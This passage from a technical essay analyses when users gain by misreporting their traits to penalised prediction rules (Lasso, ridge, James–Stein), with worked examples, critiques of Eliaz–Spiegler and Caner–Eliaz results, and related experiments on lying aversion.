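One is the belief that at most one trait matters. Then the only bias comes from shrinking that trait's effect, which pulls her prediction toward the average. Lying about the trait pulls it further in the same direction. Lying about any other trait changes nothing on average, because the estimate of a zero effect averages zero. She doesn't need to know which trait matters or by how much. When statisticians recommend Lasso, they usually have in mind a much weaker kind of sparsity, in which several traits out of a large number can matter. The example above needs only two real effects.

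The other is the belief that each trait is as likely to raise the outcome as to lower it, independently of the other traits. The user knows that her prediction will probably be biased, but not in which direction. A lie about the traits in M then raises her expected loss by the sum of E[β_k e(β_k)] over those traits. This sum can't be negative, because an effect and its average estimate have the same sign. Her beliefs can differ between traits, so she might think that smoking could matter a lot and hair color hardly at all.

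Independence is essential here. Suppose, in the no-noise example, that the patient thinks the effects are equally likely to be (1.1, −0.9, −0.9) or (−1.1, 0.9, 0.9). Each trait alone is as likely to raise the dose as to lower it. But in the first case an honest answer gives her 0.9 mg too little and the lie adds 1.1 mg, and in the second an honest answer gives her 0.9 mg too much and the lie removes 1.1 mg. She gains 0.77 by lying in either case, so she knows the lie will help even though she can't tell whether an honest answer would give her too much or too little.

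### Users with few traits, and deleting cookies

A user may also think that all the traits are alike and tend to push in the same direction. In Eliaz and Spiegler's version, she believes each effect is drawn independently from the same distribution, with a nonzero mean. Whether she should lie then depends on how many of the traits she has.

In one example, each trait records whether a cookie on the user's computer shows that she has visited a particular website. She can delete cookies but can't create fake ones, so she can lie only by hiding a visit.

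Suppose there are ten websites, and a user's ideal number of daily news stories rises by one for each site she has visited. The statistician uses a Lasso penalty that takes 0.2 off every estimated effect, and the noise is small enough that he almost never drops a website. He therefore estimates each effect as 0.8 on average, which pulls every prediction toward what would suit a user who has visited five sites. Someone who has visited only two gets 0.6 stories too many. The table gives the squared bias for different users, without the variance, which is the same for every report.

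| Sites visited, out of 10 | Honest | Deletes one cookie | Deletes all cookies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.64 | 16.00 |

Users with one or two cookies benefit from deleting one. A user with five does best to keep them all, because the rule gives her too little credit for the sites she has visited and too much for the ones she hasn't, and the two errors cancel. A user with more than five gets too few stories, and deleting cookies would make this worse. A user with no cookies has a large error but no way to correct it.

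This fits two of Eliaz and Spiegler's conclusions: honesty is best for a user who has exactly half of the traits, and deleting cookies can help only a user who has fewer than half. But they also state that it is enough to check one lie, in which the user misreports *all* the traits in the smaller group (those she has, if she has fewer than half). For cookies, that means deleting every one. The user with two cookies is a counterexample. Deleting both makes her prediction worse, so by their test she should be honest, yet deleting one cuts her loss from 0.36 to 0.04. Their proof does not cover lies about only part of the group.

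If the effects are all equal and the user knows their size, Lemma 4 gives a simple corrected condition. Let q be the share by which the penalty shrinks each effect on average. A user who has m of the K traits, where m is at least one and less than half of K, gains from some lie exactly when

q > 1 / (K + 1 − 2m).

In the example, q is 0.2. The right-hand side is 1/9 for a user with one cookie, 1/7 for a user with two and 1/5 for a user with three, so the user with three is exactly indifferent. For a given amount of shrinkage, more traits make lying more attractive to users who have few of them. With twenty websites, a user with a single cookie gains by deleting it if the penalty shrinks effects by more than about 5%.

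Caner and Eliaz treat deleting cookies as a report of zero for every trait. In this example, deleting them all helps only the user with one cookie. The others do better by hiding a little or nothing. In the survey by Cen and colleagues, people said they changed their behavior both to help the algorithm and to hide information from it. A user with two cookies who deletes one is hiding information and also helping the algorithm.

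### Shrinkage without selection

In the cookie example, users have a reason to lie even though the statistician almost never drops a website, which raises doubt about whether variable selection causes the problem. Yet Eliaz and Spiegler remark in both versions of the paper that ridge regression, which shrinks every estimate but drops none, is truthful, like least squares. They conclude that variable selection is "crucial for the incentive to misreport."

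With a single trait, ridge regression gives users no reason to lie. Eliaz and Spiegler note in *The Model Selection Curse* that adding a ridge penalty changes none of their results for that case. But a check for this report, using their Lemma 4, shows that the remark does not hold for two or more traits.

Suppose two traits have effects of −0.4 and 4, and the ridge penalty is heavy enough to halve every estimate. The average estimates are then −0.2 and 2. Take a user with neither trait, and measure outcomes from her ideal, so that the correct prediction for her is 0. The average outcome in the sample is ½ × (−0.4 + 4) = 1.8. If she is honest, her prediction is on average

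1.8 − ½ × (−0.2) − ½ × 2 = 0.9,

which gives a squared bias of 0.81. If she falsely claims the first trait, the prediction falls by 0.2 to 0.7, and the squared bias is 0.49. The noise adds the same variance to both. With a noise variance of 1 and one observation for each combination, it adds 0.375, so her expected squared error is about 1.19 if she is honest and 0.87 if she lies.

The rule gives her too high a prediction because it halves the effect of 4, and so gives too little weight to her lacking that trait. She can lower the prediction by misreporting the first trait, which has a small negative estimate. She has this reason to lie whether or not the statistician might drop a trait.

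The same thing happens with a lighter penalty. If ridge shrinks every effect by 10%, this user gains from the lie whenever the two effects have opposite signs and the first is less than a tenth the size of the second. For any ridge penalty above zero, some pair of effects makes lying worthwhile. Eliaz and Spiegler's proof that L0 and Lasso fail with two traits uses only the fact that estimates are too close to zero on average, so it also covers ridge.

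More data doesn't remove the incentive to lie if the penalty per observation stays the same. With 100 observations for each combination, the variance in the ridge example falls from 0.375 to about 0.004, but the user still gains 0.32 by lying. The model selection curse fades quickly with more data because it depends on rare samples, whereas the bias from the penalty is present in the average sample. The statistician can reduce this bias by lowering the penalty as he collects more data, but some bias remains at any fixed sample size.

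With two or more traits, even slight shrinkage therefore gives users a reason to lie under some beliefs. Dropping a trait is the extreme case, in which its estimated effect shrinks to zero. A penalized rule in this model can be truthful at every prior only if it is unbiased.

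## What exact truthfulness costs at a fixed sample size

Penalties improve accuracy by adding some bias to reduce variance, and users lie to correct that bias. A statistician who wants honest answers may therefore have to give up some accuracy. How much depends on what he knows about users' beliefs and whether he is willing to let users gain a little by lying. The results below are derived here from standard facts and Eliaz and Spiegler's balanced-sample model, not quoted from a paper.

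### A statistician who shares the user's beliefs

Truthfulness costs nothing if the statistician knows the user's prior and uses it. For each combination of traits, he works out the average ideal outcome given the prior and the sample, which statisticians call the posterior mean, and predicts that. Call it m(r) for a user who reports r. If he predicts some number a for a user whose true traits are x, her expected loss given the sample is

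E[(a − f(x))² | sample] = Var(f(x) | sample) + (a − m(x))².

If she is honest, a equals m(x) and the last term is zero. If she lies, a equals m(r) and the last term is zero or more. This holds for every sample, so it holds on average, and she can't gain by lying. (The argument assumes, as the model does, that her own traits tell her nothing about the effects β.)

The variance term is the uncertainty that remains after he sees the sample, and no prediction can reduce it. So no other rule, truthful or not, has a lower honest error under this prior. *Estimation with Quadratic Loss* (James and Stein, 1961) gives the general result that the posterior mean minimizes expected squared error averaged over the prior.

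The proof also works for unbalanced samples. Suppose a clinic has enough records of non-smokers to know their ideal dose, but a record of only one smoker, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5 mg. Under least squares, the smoker's expected squared error is 25 if she is honest. If her prior for the effect of smoking is normal with mean 4 mg and standard deviation 2 mg, she expects a squared error of 20 from lying, so she lies. A statistician with the same prior would estimate the effect by putting a weight of 4/29 on the smoker's record and 25/29 on the prior mean of 4 mg. The smoker's expected squared error when honest is then about 3.4, so she has no reason to pose as a non-smoker.

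Suppose the sample is balanced, and the user thinks that each effect comes independently from a normal distribution centered on zero but has no firm belief about the average outcome. Then the posterior mean is ridge regression with a suitable penalty. If there are ten traits and their effects are typically about as large as the standard error of the estimates, this penalty halves every estimate, and the error with honest reports is 6/11 of the least-squares error. A user who is instead sure that two effects are −0.4 and 4 would lie to a rule that halves every estimate, as in the earlier ridge example.

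Eliaz and Spiegler chose not to assume a shared prior because they want to study procedures that people actually use. They argue in *The Model Selection Curse* that for almost all priors, no familiar machine-learning procedure would exactly match the choices of a well-meaning statistician who held that prior. The priors used to justify Lasso involve the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero, and economists rarely use them.

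A statistician could ask each user for her prior as well as her traits. The equation above shows that she would do best to report both honestly, because the posterior mean under her real prior is the prediction she would choose for herself. But few patients could describe their beliefs about ten effects. A rule that suits a user's beliefs can also predict badly if those beliefs are wrong. If smoking really adds 12 mg, the rule that relies on the smoker's guess of 4 mg has an error of 48, compared with 25 for least squares.

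### A rule for users with any belief

Suppose the statistician wants all users to be honest but doesn't know what they believe. Consider rules that center the predictions on the sample average ȳ and estimate each trait's effect separately, from the difference between the average outcomes of people with and without the trait. Assume the average estimate e(β) has the same sign as the true effect β and is zero when β is zero. Least squares, L0, Lasso, ridge and their mixtures all meet these conditions, and so do rules that exaggerate effects.

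With one trait and symmetric noise, the statistician can use any mixture of the three penalties and users will still be honest, so truthfulness doesn't reduce accuracy. With two or more traits and normal noise, truthfulness requires e(b) = b for every effect size b.

The earlier argument about penalized rules also works for rules that exaggerate effects. Suppose the rule gets some effect size b wrong on average. Let trait 2 have this effect, let trait 1 have an effect β₁, and let any other effects be zero. As before, t_k is 1 if the user has trait k and −1 if she doesn't. By Lemma 4, lying about trait 1 changes her expected loss by

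t₁e(β₁) × [t₁β₁ + t₂(b − e(b))].

We can choose β₁ to be smaller in absolute value than the average mistake b − e(b), with its sign set so that t₁β₁ and t₂(b − e(b)) have opposite signs. The bracket then has the sign of its second term, and t₁e(β₁) has the opposite sign. The product is negative, so she gains by lying.

Least squares is the only unbiased rule in this class. Any other unbiased rule would differ from it by a function of the estimate that averages to zero for every true effect. With normal noise, the only such function is zero itself, a property statisticians call completeness.

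The statistician could also keep the estimates unbiased by throwing away part of a balanced sample or adding random noise to them, but this only makes the predictions worse. James and Stein note that least squares has the smallest error of all unbiased estimators.

Requiring unbiasedness also helps with incentives in a different problem. In *Optimal Estimation When Researcher and Social Preferences Are Misaligned*, Spiess (2025) considers researchers who choose among estimators to suit their own preferences. Requiring an unbiased estimate of the average treatment effect can align their aims with minimizing mean squared error. The requirement there restrains the researcher, whereas here it reassures the person who supplies the traits.

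A rule that ignores every report is also truthful, but a rule that ignores only some traits is not. Suppose smoking raises the ideal dose by 4 mg, and half the people in the sample have another condition that lowers it by 6 mg, but the form omits that condition. A smoker with the condition gets 3 mg too much on average. If she denies smoking, she gets 1 mg too little, and her squared bias falls from 9 to 1. Any real form leaves out something that some patient knows about herself, so even least squares is exactly truthful only in a model where the form covers everything that matters.

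### What least squares gives up

Let n be the total number of people in the sample and σ² the noise variance. The sample average has variance σ²/n, and each of the K estimated effects adds the same amount again to the variance of a prediction. The honest error of least squares is therefore

(K + 1) × σ²/n

for every user, whatever the true effects are. If all the effects are in fact zero, predicting the average for everyone has an error of only σ²/n. With ten traits, the truthful rule then has eleven times the error of the simplest possible one.

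The next table compares four rules for ten traits. It shows the honest error, averaged over every combination of traits a user can have, in units of σ²/n. The column headings give the true effects in standard errors of the least-squares estimates.

| Rule | All effects zero | All effects 1 standard error | All effects 3 standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Sample average for everyone | 1 | 11 | 91 |
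| Ridge, halving every estimate | 3.5 | 6 | 26 |
| James–Stein | 3 | 7.2 | 10.3 |

Ignoring the traits or shrinking them by a fixed share is a gamble, because it does well when effects are small and badly when they are large. The last row is safer. James and Stein considered the problem of estimating several means at once from normal data, with the sum of the squared errors as the loss. If X is the list of p ordinary estimates, in units of their standard error, their rule multiplies all of them by

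1 − (p − 2) / (the sum of the squares of X).

The rule therefore shrinks the estimates a lot when they are small as a group, and hardly at all when they are large. When p is three or more, its total expected error is lower than that of the ordinary estimates, whatever the true means are. If all the means are zero, the total expected error is 2, compared with p for the ordinary estimates. Efron and Morris (1975) used this rule and its relatives in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations* to predict baseball averages and estimate disease rates.

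The result carries over to prediction because, with a balanced sample, the honest error averaged over all combinations of traits is σ²/n plus a quarter of the total squared error in the estimated effects. So with three or more traits, another rule can predict better on average than least squares, and using it requires no knowledge of the true effects.

The improvement is an average over users, and some users get less accurate predictions. For any one combination of traits, the prediction estimates a single number, and no rule improves on the usual estimate of a single number at every possible value. Suppose all ten effects are positive in the setting of the table's last column. A user with all ten traits then has an error of about 18 under James–Stein, compared with 11 under least squares, because the small biases on her ten traits have the same sign and add up.

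James–Stein isn't truthful at every prior either, because it slightly underestimates a large effect and a user can offset this by lying about a small one. But it uses all the estimates together to decide how much to shrink, so it falls outside the class of rules above. The derivation leaves open whether another rule that pools the estimates could be both truthful at every prior and more accurate than least squares.

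The factor of K + 1 sounds worse than it is in Eliaz and Spiegler's model, where a sample for ten traits has at least 1,024 people and the error of least squares is therefore at most about 1% of the noise variance. But the derivation also holds for much smaller samples, provided that each trait splits the sample evenly and the traits are uncorrelated. This is possible for eleven traits with only twelve people. Least squares then has an error equal to the noise variance, so its predictions are as unreliable as a single patient's record. Predicting the average has a twelfth of that error if no trait matters.

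### Samples that are not balanced

Most real samples are unbalanced, and least squares is not truthful on them, as we saw with smokers and non-smokers. With one trait, the statistician can restore truthfulness by discarding data until the groups are equal. With 200 non-smokers, 50 smokers and 5 mg of noise, he would drop 150 of the non-smokers. The error for non-smokers would rise from 0.125 to 0.5, the same as for smokers. He can't avoid this loss of accuracy if he wants an unbiased rule, because when the trait has a very small effect, users will always choose the prediction with less variance.

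Correlated traits cause a similar problem. Suppose that half of 100 patients smoke and half drink, but 90 of them do either both or neither. Only five smokers don't drink, so least squares estimates their ideal dose imprecisely. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5 mg, the estimate for an honest patient of this kind has a variance of 2.75. If she claims to drink as well, the variance falls to 0.53, so lying lowers her expected squared error if drinking changes the ideal dose by less than about 1.5 mg.

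If there are more traits than people, many sets of effects fit the sample equally well. Least squares then has no unique solution, and no rule can be right on average for all of those sets. The one informative rule that passed the test in the balanced model therefore doesn't exist here.

### Almost truthful rules

The requirement looks much less demanding if the statistician tolerates small gains. A squared error can't be negative, so the best that any lie can do is reduce the user's loss to zero. Therefore

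gain from lying ≤ honest error.

An accurate rule is therefore close to truthful. This holds for any noise, sample or kind of model, as long as the user only wants an accurate prediction. If ten traits matter and the clinic has a balanced sample of 1,024 patients with 5 mg of noise, least squares has an expected squared error of 0.27 mg² when users are honest, which corresponds to a typical error of about half a milligram. If another rule does at least as well for each user, no user can reduce their expected squared error by more than 0.27 mg² by lying to it.

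In the balanced model with normal noise, a lie can only remove bias, so the gain is at most the squared bias.

The bound applies to each user's own error, and a rule that is accurate on average can be inaccurate for a small group. If the average error is 1, the error could still be 100 for users whose combination of traits is shared by only 1% of people. The men in the "other" race category whom Suriyakumar and colleagues studied may have been one such group.

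It is also harder to guarantee a good result for every belief than to achieve one on average. Suppose there are ten traits, no effect exceeds 4 mg, and the statistician wants to be sure that no lie gains more than 0.25. If he shrinks every effect by a share q, the bias can reach 20q mg for a user whose ten traits all act in the same direction. To keep the squared bias within 0.25, he can shrink the effects by at most 2.5%, which reduces the variance of the estimated effects by only about 5%. He can shrink them much more if he assumes that such extreme cases don't arise.

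*Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* takes the view that lies need not be a problem, since they improve predictions for the users who tell them. It calls a problem incentive-aligned if some classifier does better on data that users have altered than the best classifier does on unaltered data. This can happen because the system has a lot of data about people in general, while each user has a little information about herself. The paper concludes that such a system should give users a clear explanation of how its model works, so that they can alter their data to the best effect.

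That policy relies on users knowing whether a lie would help them. In the ridge example, the user gains 0.32 by falsely claiming a trait if its effect is −0.4, as she believes, but loses 0.48 if the effect is +0.4. Lying therefore helps her on average only if she is more than 60% sure the effect is negative. The clinic may also use her false answer to schedule her tests.

### Whether small gains lead to lies

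Testing a lie by trial and error, as a user might do by deleting cookies, is slow if the gain is small. Suppose the user in the ridge example faces many problems of the same kind, each with a fresh sample, and can see her loss in each one. She would need to be honest in about 100 of them and lie in another 100 before the average gain reached two standard errors. If ridge shrank the effects by 10% instead of half, the best lie for a user facing effects of −0.2 and 4 would gain about 0.036, and she would need about 5,600 honest trials and 5,600 lying ones.

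A user can experiment with different answers much more quickly when the statistician keeps using the same estimated rule. But she then learns the errors of that particular rule, and may find a lie that helps her even under least squares. In this model, users are guaranteed to have no reason to lie only if they can't see the estimated rule, and testing many answers effectively reveals it.

Paid advisers could pool the experience of many clients, so a gain too small for one person to notice might still support a business. Cen and colleagues mention that free tutorials, some in newspapers, already explain how to "train" a social media feed. One participant in their music experiment wanted accurate predictions but still gave a false report, pressing "like" on a Blink-182 song they hated in the hope of hearing more punk. The incentive to get good recommendations also seemed to matter more to people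 who often used Spotify, a music service, leading them to press "like" or "dislike" 4.7 more times, compared with 1.5 more times for the others.

It is hard to say how common this is. The figure of nearly half who said they steer their own services comes from ChatGPT, which classified the written answers in ten separate sessions. The average share was 47%, but the standard deviation was 19 percentage points.

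Many people also dislike lying, even when it pays. *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (Brown, Park and Velez, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of ninety papers in which people reported the result of a private die roll, or something similar, and earned more for some reports than for others. On average, they gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

Brown and colleagues tested whether a designer can use this. Their 159 subjects played in groups of two workers and a "staffer". The computer privately told each worker whether she was an expert or a beginner, and the workers' reports determined everyone's pay. A beginner earned the same whether she told the truth or claimed to be an expert. But her false claim could raise the other worker's pay, so two beginners who both lied earned $4 each instead of $2. The staffer, who made no decisions, earned $5 if both reports were true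 and $1 if both were false.

In one version, the workers chose between "Option A" and "Option B", and beginners chose the option that stood for "expert" 80% of the time. In another version with the same payoffs, they had to type "I am a beginner" or "I am an expert", and beginners claimed to be experts 35% of the time.

Two further versions added an option to decline to answer, which made telling the truth the only choice that was never worse than another, though the expected cost of a lie was only about 5 to 9 cents. With neutral labels, beginners still made the false choice 68% of the time, and the drop from 80% was not statistically significant. With explicit labels, they made it 40% of the time. Changing the labels therefore had a larger effect than adding a few cents' incentive to be honest.

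The beginners' lies took money from another person in the room, but a patient who lies to a prediction rule to get a better dose may feel that she harms nobody. She may also be dealing with a machine. In *Honesty in the digital age*, Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche ran two experiments with 848 subjects and found that people cheat for money about three times as much when they interact with a machine as when they interact with a person. But *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites studies in which people cheated less in front of a robot or digital avatar that seemed aware of the situation than when they were alone.

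An aversion to lying probably does little to stop people from deleting a cookie or pressing "like", because these acts are closer to choosing "Option B" than to typing a false sentence. It should have more effect in a clinic where a nurse asks patients whether they smoke.

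## Tuning Lasso so that lies do not pay in large samples

With enough data, a penalty might distort predictions so little that users have no reason to lie to offset the distortion. Eliaz and Spiegler kept the penalty per observation fixed as the sample grew, whereas Caner and Eliaz let it shrink and asked how small it could get before Lasso gave users a reason to lie.

They also drop the balanced sample. A user has p numerical traits, and her ideal outcome is x₁β₁ + … + x_pβ_p. The model has no intercept, so it helps to think of traits and outcomes as differences from their averages. The statistician has n observations, possibly fewer than p, but only s of the p effects differ from zero. As before, the Lasso estimates b₁, …, b_p minimize S/n + 2λ × (the sum of their absolute values).

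The noise must average zero whatever a person's traits are, but it can vary more for some people than for others. Its tails can't be too heavy, and no trait can be nearly equal to a combination of the others. The new user can come from a different population than the people in the sample.

### Splitting the cost of a lie

Let e be the error in the user's prediction when she is honest, and m the amount by which a lie moves that prediction. Her loss is e² if she tells the truth and (e + m)² if she lies. On average over samples,

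loss from lying − loss from honesty = E[m²] + E[me] + E[em].

The first term, E[m²], can't be negative. The other two are equal, and Caner and Eliaz write them separately only because they work with vectors. A lie benefits the user when these cross terms are negative and outweigh E[m²], which happens when the lie tends to counteract the error. Caner and Eliaz therefore try to show that the cross terms vanish as the sample grows.

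The product me can't be larger in size than

(sum of |b_k|) × (largest lie about any trait) × (largest trait) × (sum of |b_k − β_k|).

More data shrinks only the last factor, the total estimation error, so the question is whether that error goes to zero on average.

### Rare samples with huge errors

Under standard conditions Lasso is consistent, so its total error is very likely to be small in a large sample. That isn't enough here, because a user who wants a small average loss also has to care about the rare samples where the error is large. For example, suppose the error is 0.01 in most samples but n² in one sample out of n. As n grows, the chance of a large error goes to zero, but the average error grows like n.

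The penalty limits how bad they can get. Lasso picks the estimates with the lowest penalized total, so that total can't exceed the one for the true effects, which leave only the noise unexplained. It follows that

sum of |b_k| ≤ (average squared noise) / 2λ + sum of |β_k|.

If the noise has a standard deviation of 5 mg, the first term on the right is about 12.5 when λ is 1 and about 125 when λ is 0.1. Without a penalty there is no limit, and two traits that happen to be almost identical in the sample can get very large estimates with opposite signs.

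### The theorem

Call a sample good if it meets two requirements. The penalty λ must be at least twice the largest average product of any trait with the noise, and the traits must be distinct enough for Lasso to tell their effects apart. In a good sample the total estimation error is at most a constant times sλ. Let P be the probability that the sample is not good. Theorem 3 in Caner and Eliaz states that Lasso is truthful as n goes to infinity if

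λ ≥ P^(1/16) / √s

and

s^(3/2) × √(ln p / n) × (size of the traits) × (size of the lie) → 0.

The two sizes are averages for the user's largest trait and her largest lie. (Each is the fourth root of an average fourth power.)

The unusual exponent in the lower bound comes from the proof. The cross terms multiply four random quantities, so Caner and Eliaz need the average fourth power of the estimation error. Good samples contribute at most about (sλ)⁴ to this average. Bad samples contribute at most about √P/λ⁴, because the errors in those samples can be as large as 1/λ. The second amount is no larger than the first when λ⁸ is at least √P/s⁴, and taking the eighth root gives the bound.

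The other condition requires few real effects relative to the amount of data, and assumes that only a handful are large. If all s effects can be large, s^(3/2) becomes s². The theorem doesn't give a threshold for the expression, which falls slowly as the number of people grows. With 20 real effects and 500 traits, and leaving out the last two factors, it is about 11 for 400 people and reaches 0.1 at about 5 million.

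Caner and Eliaz interpret the lower bound on λ as protection against overfitting. If λ is too small, Lasso keeps many irrelevant traits. A user who expects this can report zero for the traits she considers irrelevant, which keeps their estimated effects out of her prediction.

### Can a high penalty still be consistent?

For Lasso to be consistent, λ must fall toward zero, normally at the rate √(ln p / n), but the theorem also requires λ to stay above a lower bound. Caner and Eliaz argue that both are possible and suggest the case where p is exponential in n. Taken literally, this would break their own assumption that s√(ln p / n) goes to zero. Slightly slower growth in p works, but the range of suitable rates is narrow under their bound for P, which allows for fairly heavy tails. With a fixed number of real effects and bounded data, ln p must then grow at least as fast as n^(7/9), but slower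 than n. Ignoring constants, the number of traits would have more than 90 digits for a sample of 1,000 people.

With normal noise, bad samples are much rarer and the two requirements are easy to reconcile. Suppose there are 40,000 people, 500 uncorrelated traits with variance 1, 20 real effects and a noise variance of 5/3. One rule of thumb starts from the average, across people, of an irrelevant trait multiplied by the noise. It sets λ near the largest such average that 500 irrelevant traits would produce by chance, which is about 0.023 here. The theorem's lower bound on λ is about 0.082.

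The larger λ makes predictions less accurate. Lasso underestimates each real effect by about λ, so the error when users are honest, averaged over users, is roughly 20λ² plus a little variance. This error is small in both cases, but it is about twelve times as large at the lower bound (about 0.135) as with the rule of thumb (about 0.011).

### Some gain always remains

The proof shows that the cross terms go to zero, but not that they are smaller than E[m²] at any particular sample size. This hardly matters for a lie that moves the prediction by a fixed amount, because E[m²] stays constant while the cross terms shrink. But a small lie makes all the terms small, and then the cross terms can still be larger than E[m²].

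Some users gain from lying at every sample size. Take a user who is sure that none of the traits matter. Her ideal outcome is zero, and she can get it by reporting zero for every trait. If she reports honestly, her outcome includes any effects Lasso found by chance. Raising λ makes these chance effects rarer but never rules them out when the noise is normally distributed. Caner and Eliaz therefore prove approximate truthfulness, meaning that any gain from lying vanishes as the sample grows.

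A shorter argument reaches the same conclusion. A user can never gain more by lying than the error they would get by reporting honestly, and under the theorem's conditions that error goes to zero. So the gain from every lie goes to zero too, and the condition on the size of the lie isn't needed.

Caner and Eliaz leave open whether a lower λ would be enough if lies can be of any size. It is enough if the statistician limits his predictions to a range that is sure to contain every ideal outcome. Rare errors then can't be huge, so whenever the predictions are consistent, the average error under honest reporting also goes to zero. The limit doesn't reduce accuracy, because moving a prediction from outside the range back into it brings it closer to the ideal outcome.

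### Exaggerating to undo the shrinkage

A high λ gives users a different reason to lie. Suppose each daily cigarette above the average raises the ideal weekly dose by 0.4 mg, but Lasso estimates 0.3 mg on average. A patient who smokes 12 more than average needs an extra 4.8 mg but gets 3.6 mg on average. If she claims to smoke 16 more than average, she gets 4.8 mg on average. Exaggerating also increases the effect of estimation noise on her dose, but she still gains as long as the estimate's standard error is below about 0.11.

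Caner and Eliaz don't discuss this lie, but it follows from the condition that defines the Lasso estimates. For every trait that Lasso keeps, the average product of the trait and the residual (the observed outcome minus the fitted value) equals λ, with the sign of the estimated effect. Multiplying by the estimates and adding up gives

average of (fitted value × residual) = λ × (sum of |b_k|).

This average is zero under least squares but positive under Lasso, which means Lasso's predictions are too close together. People with high fitted values tend to have even higher outcomes, and people with low fitted values tend to have even lower ones.

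Part of each residual is noise. Taking it out leaves

average of fitted × (ideal − fitted) = λ × (sum of |b_k|) − average of (fitted × noise).

In a good sample, the noise term is at most half of λ × (sum of |b_k|), so the left-hand side, which we call G, is positive whenever Lasso keeps at least one trait.

Now consider a user who is equally likely to have the traits of any person in the sample. If she multiplies all her traits by 1 + a, her prediction grows by the same factor, and her average loss changes by

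−2aG + a² × (average squared fitted value).

For a small enough exaggeration, the first part is larger and she gains.

She doesn't see the sample, so what counts is the average of G over samples. With normal noise, and with the sample's traits held fixed, a standard result about Lasso gives the average of the noise term as σ²/n times the expected number of traits kept. A user should therefore exaggerate if

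λ × (expected sum of |b_k|) > σ² × (expected number of traits kept) / n,

and understate her traits if the inequality goes the other way. The right-hand side is the overfitting that worries Caner and Eliaz, and the left-hand side is the shrinkage that prevents it. When λ is zero, only overfitting is left, so users facing least squares do best to understate a little. In the balanced model they couldn't, because they could only answer yes or no.

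At ordinary penalties, shrinkage has the larger effect. With 400 people, 500 traits and a noise variance of 5/3, the rule of thumb gives a λ of about 0.23. A user would then have reason to understate only if the estimates that Lasso keeps average less than 0.02 in size.

When users can report any number, no choice of λ in Lasso completely removes the incentive to lie for every prior. A user who believes that no variable has an effect wants to understate, and one who believes that several effects are large wants to exaggerate.

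Raising λ to the theorem's lower bound can increase the gain from lying. In the example with 40,000 people, suppose the 20 real effects all equal 1. At a λ of 0.082, Lasso estimates each effect as about 0.92 and the honest error is 0.135. A user can remove almost all of that error by adding 9% to all her traits. At a λ of 0.023, the honest error is only 0.011, so no lie can gain more than that on average.

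The gain from exaggeration goes to zero if λ does, but only in proportion to λ², or to ln p / n when λ shrinks at the usual rate. This is slower than in the earlier example with one trait, where the gain from the model selection curse fell exponentially.

### The simulations

Caner and Eliaz test their choice of λ on simulated samples of 100, 200 or 400 people, each with 100, 250 or 500 traits. Twenty of the traits have real effects, all equal to 1. In each setting, the new user either tells the truth or adds the same amount, 5, 2 or 0.2, to all her traits.

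In Design 1, all traits and the noise come independently from a t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the normal. In Design 2, the new user's traits come from a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has even heavier tails. Design 3 keeps that distribution for the new user but draws the sample's traits from a normal distribution in which neighboring traits have a correlation of 0.5. The table shows average squared errors for 500 traits and 400 people. The last column, which is not from the paper, gives the error from predicting zero for everyone.

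| Design | Honest / adds 5 | Honest / adds 2 | Honest / adds 0.2 | Predicting zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.36 / 334.01 | 25.03 / 71.63 | 24.36 / 24.73 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 47.70 / 350.90 | 40.95 / 92.95 | 41.45 / 42.18 | 60 |
| 3 | 17.98 / 3139.44 | 14.56 / 509.49 | 18.24 / 22.52 | 60 |

Honesty wins in every setting, and Caner and Eliaz conclude that their choice of λ makes Lasso truthful whatever the size of the lie. But these lies couldn't have worked against any linear rule. The new user's traits average zero and are independent of the sample, so her honest error is as likely to be positive as negative, whatever the estimates. Adding a constant to every trait can't offset such an error on average. The cross terms are exactly zero, and the lie simply adds

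(the constant)² × E[(sum of b_k)²]

to her loss. That would be true of least squares, of Lasso with any λ, and of estimates picked at random.

The rule shrinks its estimates strongly in Design 1. Adding 5 to every trait raises the error by 309.65, which is 25 × 12.4. The estimated effects therefore add up to about 3.5 (the square root of 12.4) in a typical sample, while the true effects add up to 20.

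Such heavy shrinkage comes from the formula for λ:

λ = [2 + C/(ln p)²]^(1/16).

A criterion that weighs fit against the number of traits kept selects C from values between 0.1 and 100. The expression in brackets is meant as an upper bound on P, the probability of a bad sample. In the theory, one part of that bound is 2 divided by a power of p, but Caner and Eliaz replace it with 2. This pushes the bound above 2, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The replacement also keeps λ above 2^(1/16), or about 1.04, however large the sample is, although the theorem assumes that λ falls toward zero.

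Tuning Lasso this way makes its predictions much less accurate. In Design 1, with 500 traits and 400 people, the error when users are honest is 24.36, only about a quarter below the 33.3 from ignoring every trait. More data hardly helps. Going from 100 to 400 people lowers the error from 26.71 to 24.36 with 500 traits, and from 25.93 to 25.89 with 100 traits. The same increase helps more in Design 3, where the error with 500 traits falls from 34.32 to 17.98. But since λ never falls below 1.04, some of the error would remain even with unlimited data.

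By a rough calculation, Lasso with the rule-of-thumb penalty of 0.23 would have an honest error between 1 and 2 in Design 1 with 500 traits and 400 people. Caner and Eliaz report no conventionally tuned Lasso for comparison. They say that cross-validation, which picks the penalty that predicts best on held-out data, gave qualitatively the same results, but give no figures.

They also don't test the lies that theory suggests. By another rough calculation, a user in Design 1 who reported triple the true value of every trait would cut her expected error from about 24 to about 15. With unlimited data and the same λ, the right multiple would cut it to zero, because Lasso would shrink all 20 effects by the same proportion. Reporting zero for the irrelevant traits would gain little in this design, because the penalty is so high that Lasso rarely includes them. That lie would be more interesting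 to test at a low λ, where Caner and Eliaz expect the problem.

The simulated data don't meet the theorem's assumptions either. The proof uses high moments of the noise, which are infinite for a t distribution with five degrees of freedom. In Designs 2 and 3, the user's traits don't even have a finite fourth moment. This makes the averages unstable. With 100 traits and 200 people, three runs of Design 2 give honest errors of 39.25, 59.58 and 44.02, although the lie doesn't affect this error.

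### Later versions of the result

A September 2021 revision, *Should Humans Lie to Machines* (Caner and Eliaz, 2021), extends the theorem to the conservative Lasso, which penalizes traits less if their effects looked large in a first round of estimation. This version should weaken the motive to exaggerate because it shrinks the large effects less.

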